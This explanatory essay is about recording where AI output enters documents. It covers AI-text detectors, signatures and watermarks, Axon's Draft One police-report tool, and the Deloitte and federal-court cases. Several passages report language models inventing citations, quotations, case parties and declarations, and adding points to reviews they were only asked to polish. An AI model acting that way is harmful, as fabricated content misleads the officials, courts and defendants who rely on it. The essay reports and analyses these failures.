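# Recording where AI output enters documents and decisions

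## What it means for AI involvement to be hidden in a document

AI involvement in a document is hidden when the person relying on the document cannot tell that a model wrote or altered part of it. That involvement belongs to the document's provenance, which is its history: what went into it, which people and tools worked on it, and in what order. Office documents have had mixed histories for as long as people have pasted from old reports and forwarded each other's paragraphs. Many documents are now composite in a newer sense, because language models or image generators produced or changed some of their parts. This can become hidden without any dishonesty, when each contributor knows about their own tool but doesn't think to mention it when passing on the result.

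In the invented example used throughout, an analyst at a public agency writes a ten-page funding memo of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit that language models read and write). The memo recommends a grant, and an official reads it before deciding on the grant.

### The memo's path

The memo's toolchain, meaning the sequence of tools and organisations it passes through before it reaches its reader, begins with a video call in which the analyst interviews the applicant. A meeting tool then summarises the recording. The analyst can read the summary but can't see which model the tool's vendor ran that day. To find out what the summary leaves out, the analyst would have to spend an hour replaying the recording.

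A contractor then emails a 400-token passage on local conditions. The contractor wrote it in Portuguese and had a model translate it. The analyst receives good English under the contractor's name, without the original or any mention of a translation.

The chart comes from a colleague, who asked an image generator for a bar chart of the project's costs and attached the picture. Unlike a spreadsheet chart, the picture contains no underlying data, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether the bar heights match the budget.

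Finally, the analyst runs the word processor's assistant over the rest of the text and accepts its suggestions. The screen shows the old and new wording side by side until the analyst accepts the changes, then only the new wording. The analyst exports the memo to PDF. The official receives ten pages in one typeface with one name on the cover, and has no particular reason to ask for a recording, a Portuguese draft, an image prompt or an earlier version.

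### Four questions about one document

If the official asks whether anyone used AI, the truthful answer is yes, but the official learns little from it. The polling firm Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week. Three people contributed to the memo. If each independently had a 32% chance of being a frequent user, the chance that at least one of them was would be about 69%, before anyone had read the memo. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls a bare statement that AI helped prepare a manuscript "often true but weak".

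The official probably also wants to know whether a model was involved, which model it was, which parts it was used for, and whether a person checked those parts. For the memo, the answers differ from part to part.

| Part of the memo | What a model did | Who could name the model | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview summary | Condensed a recording | The tool's vendor | Nobody replayed the recording |
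| 400-token passage | Translated from Portuguese | The contractor | The contractor, who reads both languages |
| Chart | Drew the picture | The colleague | Nobody compared it with the budget |
| Remaining text | Reworded the analyst's draft | The word processor's maker | The analyst, in one reading |

The official could learn which model was used and still not know whether it had corrected a comma or invented a bar in the chart. Knowing exactly where the model's output appears would not show whether anyone had checked it. The translated passage, a tenth of the memo's text, came word for word from a model, yet it was the part a competent person checked most carefully. The statement that a person reviewed the memo would also be true, but it would leave the official just as wrong about the chart.

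Xexéo's proposal uses separate scales for changes to the text, AI's part in producing it, and review. The first runs from no change in form to a restructured argument, the second from fully human writing to a multi-step AI pipeline, and the third from no review to independent validation. An AI-generated paragraph can therefore score high on review while a human-written one scores zero. The scheme depends on contributors filling it in honestly, and Xexéo concedes that people may not reliably tell neighbouring levels apart.

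Whether AI was involved in a document can have more than one answer, because a model can supply the wording, the ideas or both. In August 2026 Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor of the paper's opinion pages defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, point out that the editor offered no evidence from the writing process. They built a detector that works from an outline of a text instead of its wording. When people wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI-made outlines, their detector flagged 68% of the stories and Pangram flagged 8%. Their detector also flagged the ideas in the op-ed, though Rajendhran and colleagues add that a model's prediction is not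 direct evidence of how the piece was written.

The contractor's passage expresses human ideas in AI-generated wording. The interview summary is harder to classify because the claims are the applicant's, but a model selected which ones to keep.

### Hash, signature, metadata and watermark

Most proposals for recording such histories combine a few basic techniques. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's exact bytes. If the analyst notes the PDF's hash and someone later changes one digit of the grant, the hash no longer matches. It will usually also stop matching if someone exports the same ten pages again, because the new file has different bytes even when the words are the same. A hash contains no information about who made the file.

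To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from the data, in practice from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. The contractor could sign the sentence "A model translated this passage and I checked it" together with the passage's hash. A signed statement tied to an item in this way is called an attestation, and software developers already use attestations to record how they built a program. The signature would still be valid if the contractor had not checked the translation.

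Metadata is information stored with or beside the content but not shown on the page. The memo's PDF might list the analyst as author, a date, and the program that exported it. Anyone with a suitable editor can change these fields if they are unsigned. Content Credentials, a standard for recording edit histories, address this weakness by signing the metadata.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, which a detector with the right key can find. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from NIST, the US standards agency, makes this the defining difference from metadata, since a watermark's information is in the pixels or words rather than in a separate channel. The image generator could have watermarked the chart by shifting its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. A phone photograph of the page might still carry the pattern, since the best watermarks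 can survive screenshots and pictures of pictures, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Text watermarks put the pattern into the choice of words. NIST notes that a watermark may encode nothing beyond its own presence, which here would show that a certain generator drew the chart, but not whether the bars are right.

### Records made at the time and guesses made afterwards

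Someone has to create all of these records during the work, or at least before the file goes to the next person. The main appeal of style-based detection is that it needs only the finished text, so the official could paste the memo into a detector without anyone's cooperation.

AI detection now works very well on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose models a text and a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English. The AI detector Pangram did equally well and flagged none of the human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. However, Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest system in the test, identified the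 exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

So the case against relying on style can no longer be that detectors are crude. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a more durable argument, and it starts from a bound on any detector whatever. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that a human source produces the text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that an AI source does, with both sources equally likely beforehand. The best possible detector picks the likelier source for each text, so it errs whenever the less likely one was at work. Its average error is

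$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)],$$

where TV, the total variation, runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text. At a total variation of 0.9, even a perfect detector gets 5% of texts wrong, and better training cannot help.

The bound alone is not a serious problem, because the figures from Desai and colleagues suggest that wholly human and wholly AI texts overlap little in practice. The next step in Schnell's argument matters more for the memo. The label "AI" or "human" reduces a document's full history to one bit, and a detector has to infer that bit from the words alone, but different histories can produce the same words. If the analyst had replayed the recording, found the summary accurate and changed nothing, the memo would be identical to the one whose summary nobody checked,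 and no detector that reads only the text could tell them apart.

The compression also depends on how AI prose is defined. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that has passed through a model counts as AI prose, including one set of documents in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The two could label the memo's polished pages differently and both be correct by their own definitions.

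Detectors' measured errors are concentrated in texts that mix human and AI writing. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish human-written reviews of about 350 words, roughly the length of the contractor's passage. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and its competitor GPTZero 3.4%. Saha and colleagues warn that neither figure applies directly to a ten-page document. A newer detector did worse on polished reviews from the same dataset. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that it flagged between 17% and 42% of them, even with its threshold set to flag only 0.005% of human texts. Saha and colleagues also found that models sometimes added points the reviewer had never made when they were not explicitly told to preserve the content, so "polishing" can be a misleading description.

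Detection does not always get easier as AI edits more of a document. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) put human documents, including government reports, through eight rounds of AI revision. One open detector did better on reports with 15% of their sentences edited than on reports with all of them edited. Half-edited versions, which a model had also compressed, were often harder to detect than either extreme.

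A clean result from a detector is also weak evidence that a document contains no AI text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained detectors on abstracts rewritten by a vendor's earlier models and tested them on abstracts rewritten by its next model. The detectors usually still worked, but in the worst case their detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8% from one model generation to the next. An earlier version of the Pangram detector also missed most rewrites by the newer model in that case, though it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

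*MixDetect*, by Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), comes closest to identifying which parts of a document AI edited. It scores each word for signs of AI editing and, given one edited and one unedited word at random, ranks the edited word higher about 88% of the time. That is impressive for a guess, but Bao and colleagues could train and test it only because they had a record of the changes in the drafts from before and after editing. It gives deletions no score, because a deleted word has no position in the finished text, so it could not flag a caveat that the assistant cut from the memo's budget section.

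If the official sees a screen reading "98% AI-generated", Schnell notes that the number could be a probability, a share of sentences or simply a rescaled model score. The reliability of even a yes-or-no flag depends on how common AI text is among the documents checked. A detector might catch 95% of AI documents and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 documents are AI-generated, it raises about 590 flags, of which only 95, or 16%, are right. If half are AI-generated, 95% of the flags are right.

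GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for Schnell's paper and drafted portions of it, and Schnell then rewrote most sections and corrected the mathematics. Readers know this from Schnell's own account, which they have to take on trust. A signature on that account would show who vouched for it but, as Schnell says of signed records generally, would not establish that it was true or complete.

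## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, made by Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Axon chose not to keep a history of each part of the report, whereas in the invented memo that history was lost because nobody thought to pass it on. Nobody knows how many US departments use such tools, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) found that the number in Michigan is small but growing.

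An officer typically finishes a police report in about an hour. Yet, as Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the report is often the only official account of an incident, and it shapes decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains.

### From the recording to the courtroom

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a draft report. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The officer can also dictate or type extra details, which the model rewrites and includes in the narrative. By default the tool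 is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest, but agencies can change this.

Draft One does not process the video. If nobody describes a shove aloud, it can enter the report only if the officer adds it or the model guesses it, so Axon advises officers to narrate what they see while recording. Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the draft contains a bracketed prompt for the officer to fill in. The model writes in the first person by default, so it may generate a sentence beginning "I saw" without having processed any video.

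Agencies can turn on settings meant to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which the agency can set between 10% and 40%. Deleting or moving words counts as a change. Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection. They then submit the report in Axon's own records system or paste it into another company's system.

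Prosecutors read the report when deciding on charges, the defence searches it for inconsistencies, and a judge may rely on it before anyone has testified. A speech recogniser, a language model and an officer have all shaped the account, but the text does not show what each contributed.

Some errors are easy to catch. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a draft from Heber City which stated that the officer had become a frog, after the camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background. In a September 2024 memo that GeekWire obtained, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, described a less obvious error in an otherwise excellent report, which mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

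### Why Axon did not keep the first draft

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save the model's first draft or any later versions, so the draft was gone once an officer had pasted the text into another records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that the company did not store the original "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and their attorneys.

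Axon gave a different reason in its reply to the investigation, included in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It said that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which agencies have long kept only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for the content. Another Axon executive had compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft. The comparison is fair for an officer's own revisions, but as EFF argues, the software generates the Draft One draft, and deleting it destroys the only copy of what the software contributed.

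Some agencies could not list the reports written with Axon's Draft One. Axon's logs recorded when an officer had requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but auditors had to check them one officer or one report at a time. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the words "Draft One" in the disclosure it put at the bottom of each one. In Frederick, Colorado, an Axon representative first told the police that no filter existed for these reports, then exported the data and explained that the company tracked this internally.

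Palm Beach's method depends on an automatic header or footer. According to Axon's guide, officers can delete this text before copying the draft, although the log will still show that they requested it.

Axon has since changed the product on both points. By September 2025 it offered administrators reports on how many drafts each user had generated and how many they had submitted or copied. It also announced a setting, due in December 2025, for keeping original drafts to support new legislation. The setting is off by default. When an agency turns it on, the system stores the model's text from before the officer began editing, and administrators can download it as a plain text file. The system still does not save the edited versions.

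### What a first draft can establish

If a report wrongly states that a suspect made a threatening gesture and the first draft wasn't saved, the only way to find out whether the error came from the model or the officer is to ask the officer. The King County memo anticipates a case in which an officer testifies that the report is accurate, the defence proves otherwise, and the officer blames the AI, but "there will be no draft report to confirm" the officer's claim. A dishonest officer could therefore blame the AI with little risk of contradiction, and even an honest officer could not prove that the AI was at fault.

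Cross-examination is also harder without the AI draft. A defence lawyer who had the draft could point out that a sentence in the report matches the model's wording exactly and ask what the officer actually remembers. The lawyer could also ask why the officer deleted a line in which the suspect denied everything, a deletion that the final report alone would not reveal.

The third loss affects oversight of the tool as a whole. Let $m$ be the share of drafts in which the model makes a certain kind of error, and $c$ the share of those errors that officers catch. If officers add no such errors of their own, the share of final reports containing one is

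$$m(1-c).$$

Suppose an audit finds a particular error in 1% of final reports. The model might have made it in 20% of drafts, with officers catching 95% of cases, or in 2% of drafts, with officers catching half. The remedy would be a better model in the first case and better review in the second, but an auditor couldn't tell the two apart from the final reports alone. They would also need the first drafts, and the recordings to check them against.

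Axon itself is better placed to learn from officers' corrections. Axon (2025) says it uses a language model to summarise officers' edits to Draft One drafts, removing personal details and keeping the resulting insights indefinitely.

Even a saved first draft would not always show whether a detail came from the officer or the model, because Draft One does not store the details that an officer dictates or types before the model starts writing. It records only whether the officer supplied any. If the draft mentions a threatening gesture and the audio does not, the officer may have added it or the model may have made it up. Saving the officer's additions with the draft would show which happened, and would add a few lines of text per report.

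### The laws in California and Utah

Of these two states, only California requires police to keep the first draft. The state's public defenders' association sponsored the bill, SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Penal Code section 13663*. Draft One supports, to varying degrees, the main duties the law places on police agencies.

| What the law requires | What Draft One provides, according to Axon's guide |
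|---|---|
| (a)(1) A prominent notice on each page or in the body of the report, naming every AI program used | An optional header or footer, which officers can delete |
| (a)(2) The officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | A typed name under a statement that agencies can reword |
| (b)(1) The first draft, kept for as long as the official report | Optional storage, off by default |
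| (c) An audit trail, kept for the same period, identifying who used the AI and which footage they used | Logs of the user and the recordings |

California law requires the notice to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." Axon's default acknowledgement names Draft One but omits that sentence, so agencies in California have to write their own. The law also requires officers to vouch for the facts, while the default has them vouch for their recollection.

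Under clause (b)(2), no draft counts as the officer's statement. This probably makes it harder for a lawyer to treat the model's draft as an earlier, conflicting version of the officer's account, though it does not stop the lawyer from asking about the changes. Clause (d) bars vendors from sharing, selling or otherwise using police information except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. It does let them access the data to improve accuracy and reduce bias, but outside researchers get no equivalent access.

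The definitions in clause (e) cover tools that draft reports from camera footage or from an officer's dictation. On a narrow reading, they would not cover an officer who pasted typed notes into a general-purpose chatbot. The definitions also describe the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which does not clearly describe the output of a tool that adds the officer's own details before anyone sees a draft.

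An earlier version of the California bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. The enacted version, which requires them to keep only the first, is easier to follow and preserves most of the important information, because comparing the first draft with the final report shows the overall changes. The comparison cannot show whether the officer or a supervisor made them. The law also does not require a hash of the stored draft, which would let a court check that nobody had altered it later. It sets no penalty and does not itself require police to give the draft to the defence.

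Keeping drafts long enough may be harder than saving them. Draft One can delete stored drafts automatically when the retention period for their recordings ends. Axon warns agencies not to use this option if they must keep reports longer than recordings. An agency that missed the warning could comply with the law for years, then break it when the software began deleting drafts. Matching drafts to final reports could also take work. If the officer pasted the report into another company's system, administrators can search for the stored draft by officer or recording, but not by the final report.

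Utah's law requires much less than California's. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content and a certification that its author has reviewed it for accuracy. It is broader than California's law in one respect, since it covers any law enforcement record that generative AI helped to create. But it does not require police to keep a first draft or an audit trail, so it would not have required them to keep the draft containing the Heber City frog, which appeared about seven months after the law took effect.

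Little public evidence shows how well Californian agencies have complied in 2026. Axon leaves draft storage off by default, so each agency has to turn it on, and no public count shows how many have. Some agencies are still deciding whether to use such tools. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, reports that the department had prohibited AI-written reports earlier in the year. On 31 July it asked vendors for information about a tool that would help officers write reports, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million.

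### Time saved and accuracy

Agencies mostly buy these tools to save time. The best test so far is *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use Draft One, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference in the time from opening a report to submitting it.

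The trial's main estimate was that Draft One saved 30 minutes per report, but the plausible range ran from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. A few extremely long reports caused most of that uncertainty. When Adams and colleagues dropped the longest 5%, Draft One users took about 3 minutes longer on reports that otherwise took about 47 minutes, with a plausible range from 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost. That result is hard to reconcile with the 82% saving that an officer described in Axon's publicity. However, the trial timed the whole report, including data entry on every person and piece of property, so it could have missed a modest saving on the narrative alone.

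Departments' own figures are more favourable. KQED reports that in Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. Officers may have used Draft One for simpler incidents, which would produce a gap like this even if the tool saved no time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because, according to EFF, reviewing the drafts reduced the time officers saved.

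The evidence on quality is weaker and mixed. In Axon's *Draft One* quality study, 24 experts who did not know which reports used AI rated the AI-assisted ones better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The summary of results does not mention accuracy. In an independent blind test, Adams and co-authors asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors saw no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. According to figures quoted by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, this difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

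That finding deserves some caution because it concerns how accurate the reports seemed to the supervisors and is only moderately significant (p = 0.038) on one of several measures. Newer models may also write better drafts than the one in the Manchester trial, though no model can get details from audio if nobody said them aloud. Neither quality study separates the model's errors from the officers' corrections, a comparison that saved drafts would make possible.

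### Whether the officer's signature is enough

Axon's reply implies that the origin of each sentence matters little because the officer has signed the whole report. This is largely right about who is responsible, since an officer who signs a false report cannot blame software any more than a template. The EU similarly exempts some AI-generated text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

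But a prosecutor or judge also needs to know whether the report is true, and how much the signature helps with that depends on how carefully the officer reviewed the draft. The King County memo warned that an officer checking a large amount of material on deadline could easily miss an error like the wrongly placed colleague. Axon's settings can force an officer to change the text, but not to compare it with the recording. When an agency creates a new user role in Axon's system, the default permissions let people in that role read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the video or audio. Unless an administrator changes this, an officer in that role would have to check the draft against their memory and a transcript that may contain the same mistakes.

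Supervisors do not reliably provide a second check. In the blind test by Adams and co-authors, they did no better than chance at identifying which reports used AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%.

Defenders of the signature could point to the footage, which still exists and is better evidence than any draft if someone watches it. But in an essay republished by The Good Men Project, Ferguson points out that the US system relies on plea bargains for more than 95% of cases, so there may never be a chance to check whether an AI-drafted report captured the scene accurately. A saved draft would make a limited check quicker. A lawyer with an hour could see which sentences the officer had left exactly as the model wrote them, and replay the footage behind those first.

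King County's prosecutors were unwilling to rely on officers' signatures, and in September 2024 their office became the first in the country to announce publicly that it would not accept AI-generated police reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution. Its memo left open the possibility of accepting them once the technology improves. A spokesperson later told FOX 13 Seattle, in *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, that the office did not want good police work "accidentally spoiled by a very simple and unintended error through AI".

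## A government report and two court orders containing undisclosed AI text

Police departments that use Draft One know that a model wrote the first version of a report, but in 2025 the Australian government paid for a consultant's report without knowing that a model had completed its references. That year, two US federal judges also issued error-filled decisions that their staff had prepared with AI. In all three cases, people outside the organisation responsible noticed the errors first, and the explanation came weeks or months later.

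### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a business news site. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

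Deloitte and the employment department had discussed AI in advance. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said it had submitted a proposal covering the tools, their risks and the safeguards. The employment department then agreed to one use of AI, which was to help analyse the system's code with a set of ChatGPT-based tools running on the department's own cloud account.

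Near the end of the project, Deloitte's team used AI for two more tasks. It asked a model to shorten a prepared summary of a court case, and gave it a source list and draft citations to complete and format. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, an internal Deloitte system that ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Deloitte described both tasks as "publishing related", but completing a citation means supplying missing facts, and a language model can produce a plausible title and page range for a book that does not exist.

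The department checked the references only lightly before publication. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems on 1 July, of which nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had evidently clicked on the links, but the invented works that the media later reported had no links.

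On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* contacted the department with a list of errors from a welfare academic. *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an article in the human-resources trade publication HRD, credits Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney with first exposing the false references. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an apparently non-existent article by another academic and gave the wrong title for a real one.

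The department asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. That evening Deloitte replied that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only", and did not mention AI. One of the non-existent books appeared in six footnotes of the final report, each citing different pages. Deloitte proposed replacing all six with the same real book chapter, without page numbers.

Five days later the journalist pointed out an error in the main text. The report attributed a quotation to the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about the government's automated welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's orders contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Deloitte's team had asked a model to summarise this case.

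Deloitte described its use of AI for these tasks in its 2 September letter to the Department of Finance and said it had already told the employment department what caused the errors. The employment department disputed this in its reply, which it released with other correspondence (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never attributed them to AI. The department asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte withdrew its claim on 12 September, HRD reports, and later repaid the instalment, which was about 22% of the contract.

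### What the corrected report disclosed

Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, and the department published it a week later. In the accompanying letter, Deloitte told the department it had corrected the citations, revised the *Amato* summary and updated the methodology "to record the agreed use" of an AI tool chain. According to HRD, the corrected report identified the model as GPT-4o, running on the department's system, and mentioned no other AI use.

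The new disclosure therefore covered the code analysis, which the department had approved from the start and which Deloitte had not blamed for the false references. It left out the use of MyAssist and ordinary ChatGPT that Deloitte had said caused the false references. Someone who read the methodology would have learned which model was involved but drawn the wrong conclusion about which use of AI had caused the errors.

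Deloitte's accounts of its checking are also hard to reconcile. In its letter of 2 September, it told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed output from MyAssist and the approved code tools, catching some errors and missing others. That passage did not mention any review of output from ordinary ChatGPT. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts could both be true if someone reviewed the output less carefully than the firm's policy required. The released letters do not show who checked which passage, or what they checked it against.

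### Orders by Judges Neals and Wingate

In June 2025, in a securities lawsuit, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion that attributed invented quotations to the defendants. In an unrelated case on 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, Wingate's order misquoted the law, named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, and relied on declarations by four people who had no part in it.

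Lawyers in both cases pointed out errors, and the judges withdrew and replaced their decisions. The public explanation came only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. The judges sent their replies, dated 20 and 21 October, to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which forwarded them to the senator.

Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. The intern's law school also prohibited this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", in Wingate's words, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*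 (2025).

Both judges also said the decisions had gone out without their chambers' usual review, according to GigaLaw's *Two Federal Judges Admit Using AI to Prepare 'Error-Ridden' Orders* (2025). So false statements got into court orders through both the use of AI and the staff's release of documents that nobody had properly checked.

Judge Neals put his oral ban on AI in research and drafting into writing, while Judge Wingate added a second, independent review of drafts. Wingate's approach seems more likely to work, because a review can catch an error whether or not anyone admits to using AI. The intern had already ignored the oral ban, and a stricter one gives the next intern more reason to hide AI use.

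Both judges replaced their original orders. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Senator Grassley called on them to restore the originals to the docket, the court's public list of filings, to preserve "a transparent history". Without the originals, a reader of the docket could not see which facts or arguments had changed. Similarly, a defence lawyer cannot examine an officer's edits if the police have not kept the first draft.

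### Where knowledge of the AI use stopped

In each case somebody knew that AI was involved, but did not pass this on with the document.

| Document | Path to the reader | Where the knowledge stopped | Main check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte's team, the department, the public | Between Deloitte and the department | Deloitte's review, then the department's quality control |
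| Neals's opinion | Intern, chambers, docket, parties | With the intern | The judge's review |
| Wingate's order | Law clerk, chambers, docket, parties | Before the order reached the parties, and perhaps with the clerk | The judge's review |

The Australian department had sensibly agreed in writing how Deloitte could use AI. That agreement may have made the problem harder to spot, because an official who knew about the code analysis could already answer whether the project involved AI. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone had used a model on the text or references since the agreement.

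The parties in court were in a weaker position than a client. A lawyer who finds an invented quotation in an opponent's brief can ask the judge to demand an explanation, but has no comparable power over the judge. Mississippi's lawyers could tell Wingate that the declarations in the order did not exist, but could not make him disclose how the declarations got there, which affects whether the rest of the reasoning deserves trust. An answer came only after the chair of the committee that oversees the federal courts sent a letter.

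### Would checking the citations have been enough?

A reasonable objection is that recording AI use is an elaborate substitute for ordinary checking. A competent person who looked up every source would have found the false ones without knowing whether a model or a person had made them up.

The objection is right about the false citations. After the story broke, the department checked each footnote. Of about 140 entries for the final report, it marked about a third as needing review. Many of these had minor faults, such as a misspelt name or an outdated link, but for about 20 the checker could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist. An official could have done the same work before publication without knowing anything about AI. The check also found errors that people commonly make, which a search limited to AI-generated text might have missed.

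The same applies to the court orders. Comparing Wingate's order with the case file would have shown that the four declarations were not in it. Checking only the legal citations might have missed this, which is a reason to check facts as well as case names.

Ordinary checking often fails, but nobody knows how often. The best-known count is the AI Hallucination Cases database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. It lists court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, typically false citations in a party's filing. It omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It also does not record the total number of filings, so it cannot show what share contain false citations. A rise in the count could reflect more invented material, closer checking or both.

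Even a careful manual check can be inconsistent. Five footnotes in Deloitte's report gave the wrong number for the same ombudsman's report. The department's checker flagged three of them and marked the other two "Accurate". The checker also passed a footnote whose web address ended in repeated fragments like "dewr.gov.au+2". These look like the source labels that are included when people copy an answer from ChatGPT's web search, though the released documents do not explain them. If that is what they are, the report contained visible evidence of ChatGPT use, but someone checking only whether the source existed had no reason to notice it.

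A record would have helped most on 22 August, when Deloitte had to work out how much of the report was affected. The journalist had named four works, and Deloitte's letter that evening dealt with those four. With a two-line log of the late AI tasks, with entries like "shortened the *Amato* summary" and "completed the citations", someone at Deloitte would have checked page 58 and found the invented quotation five days before the journalist did. The first entry would also have made it hard for the firm to assure its client that the main text was unaffected.

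This advantage grows when checking takes more work. Looking up a book takes minutes, but finding out whether a summary leaves out an important qualification means reading the original. If a reviewer has one day for a 100-page report, knowing which three pages came from a model is valuable. The reviewer should still sample the other pages, because people make mistakes and logs can be incomplete.

A record of AI use, however detailed, cannot show whether a source supports the claim attached to it. Someone has to read the source. One of the disputed footnotes cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title. In an enquiry, the journalist said that Carney argued in the article against the kind of position Deloitte had used it to support. Deloitte called that reading misguided.

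Human authorship doesn't guarantee good references either. Deloitte told officials that it had used no AI in reviewing the defective report, according to HRD. Yet Rudge complained that the corrected version replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, suggesting that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence. Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations both maintain that the findings and recommendations did not change. In February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version, according to its page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

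### Finding the other affected documents

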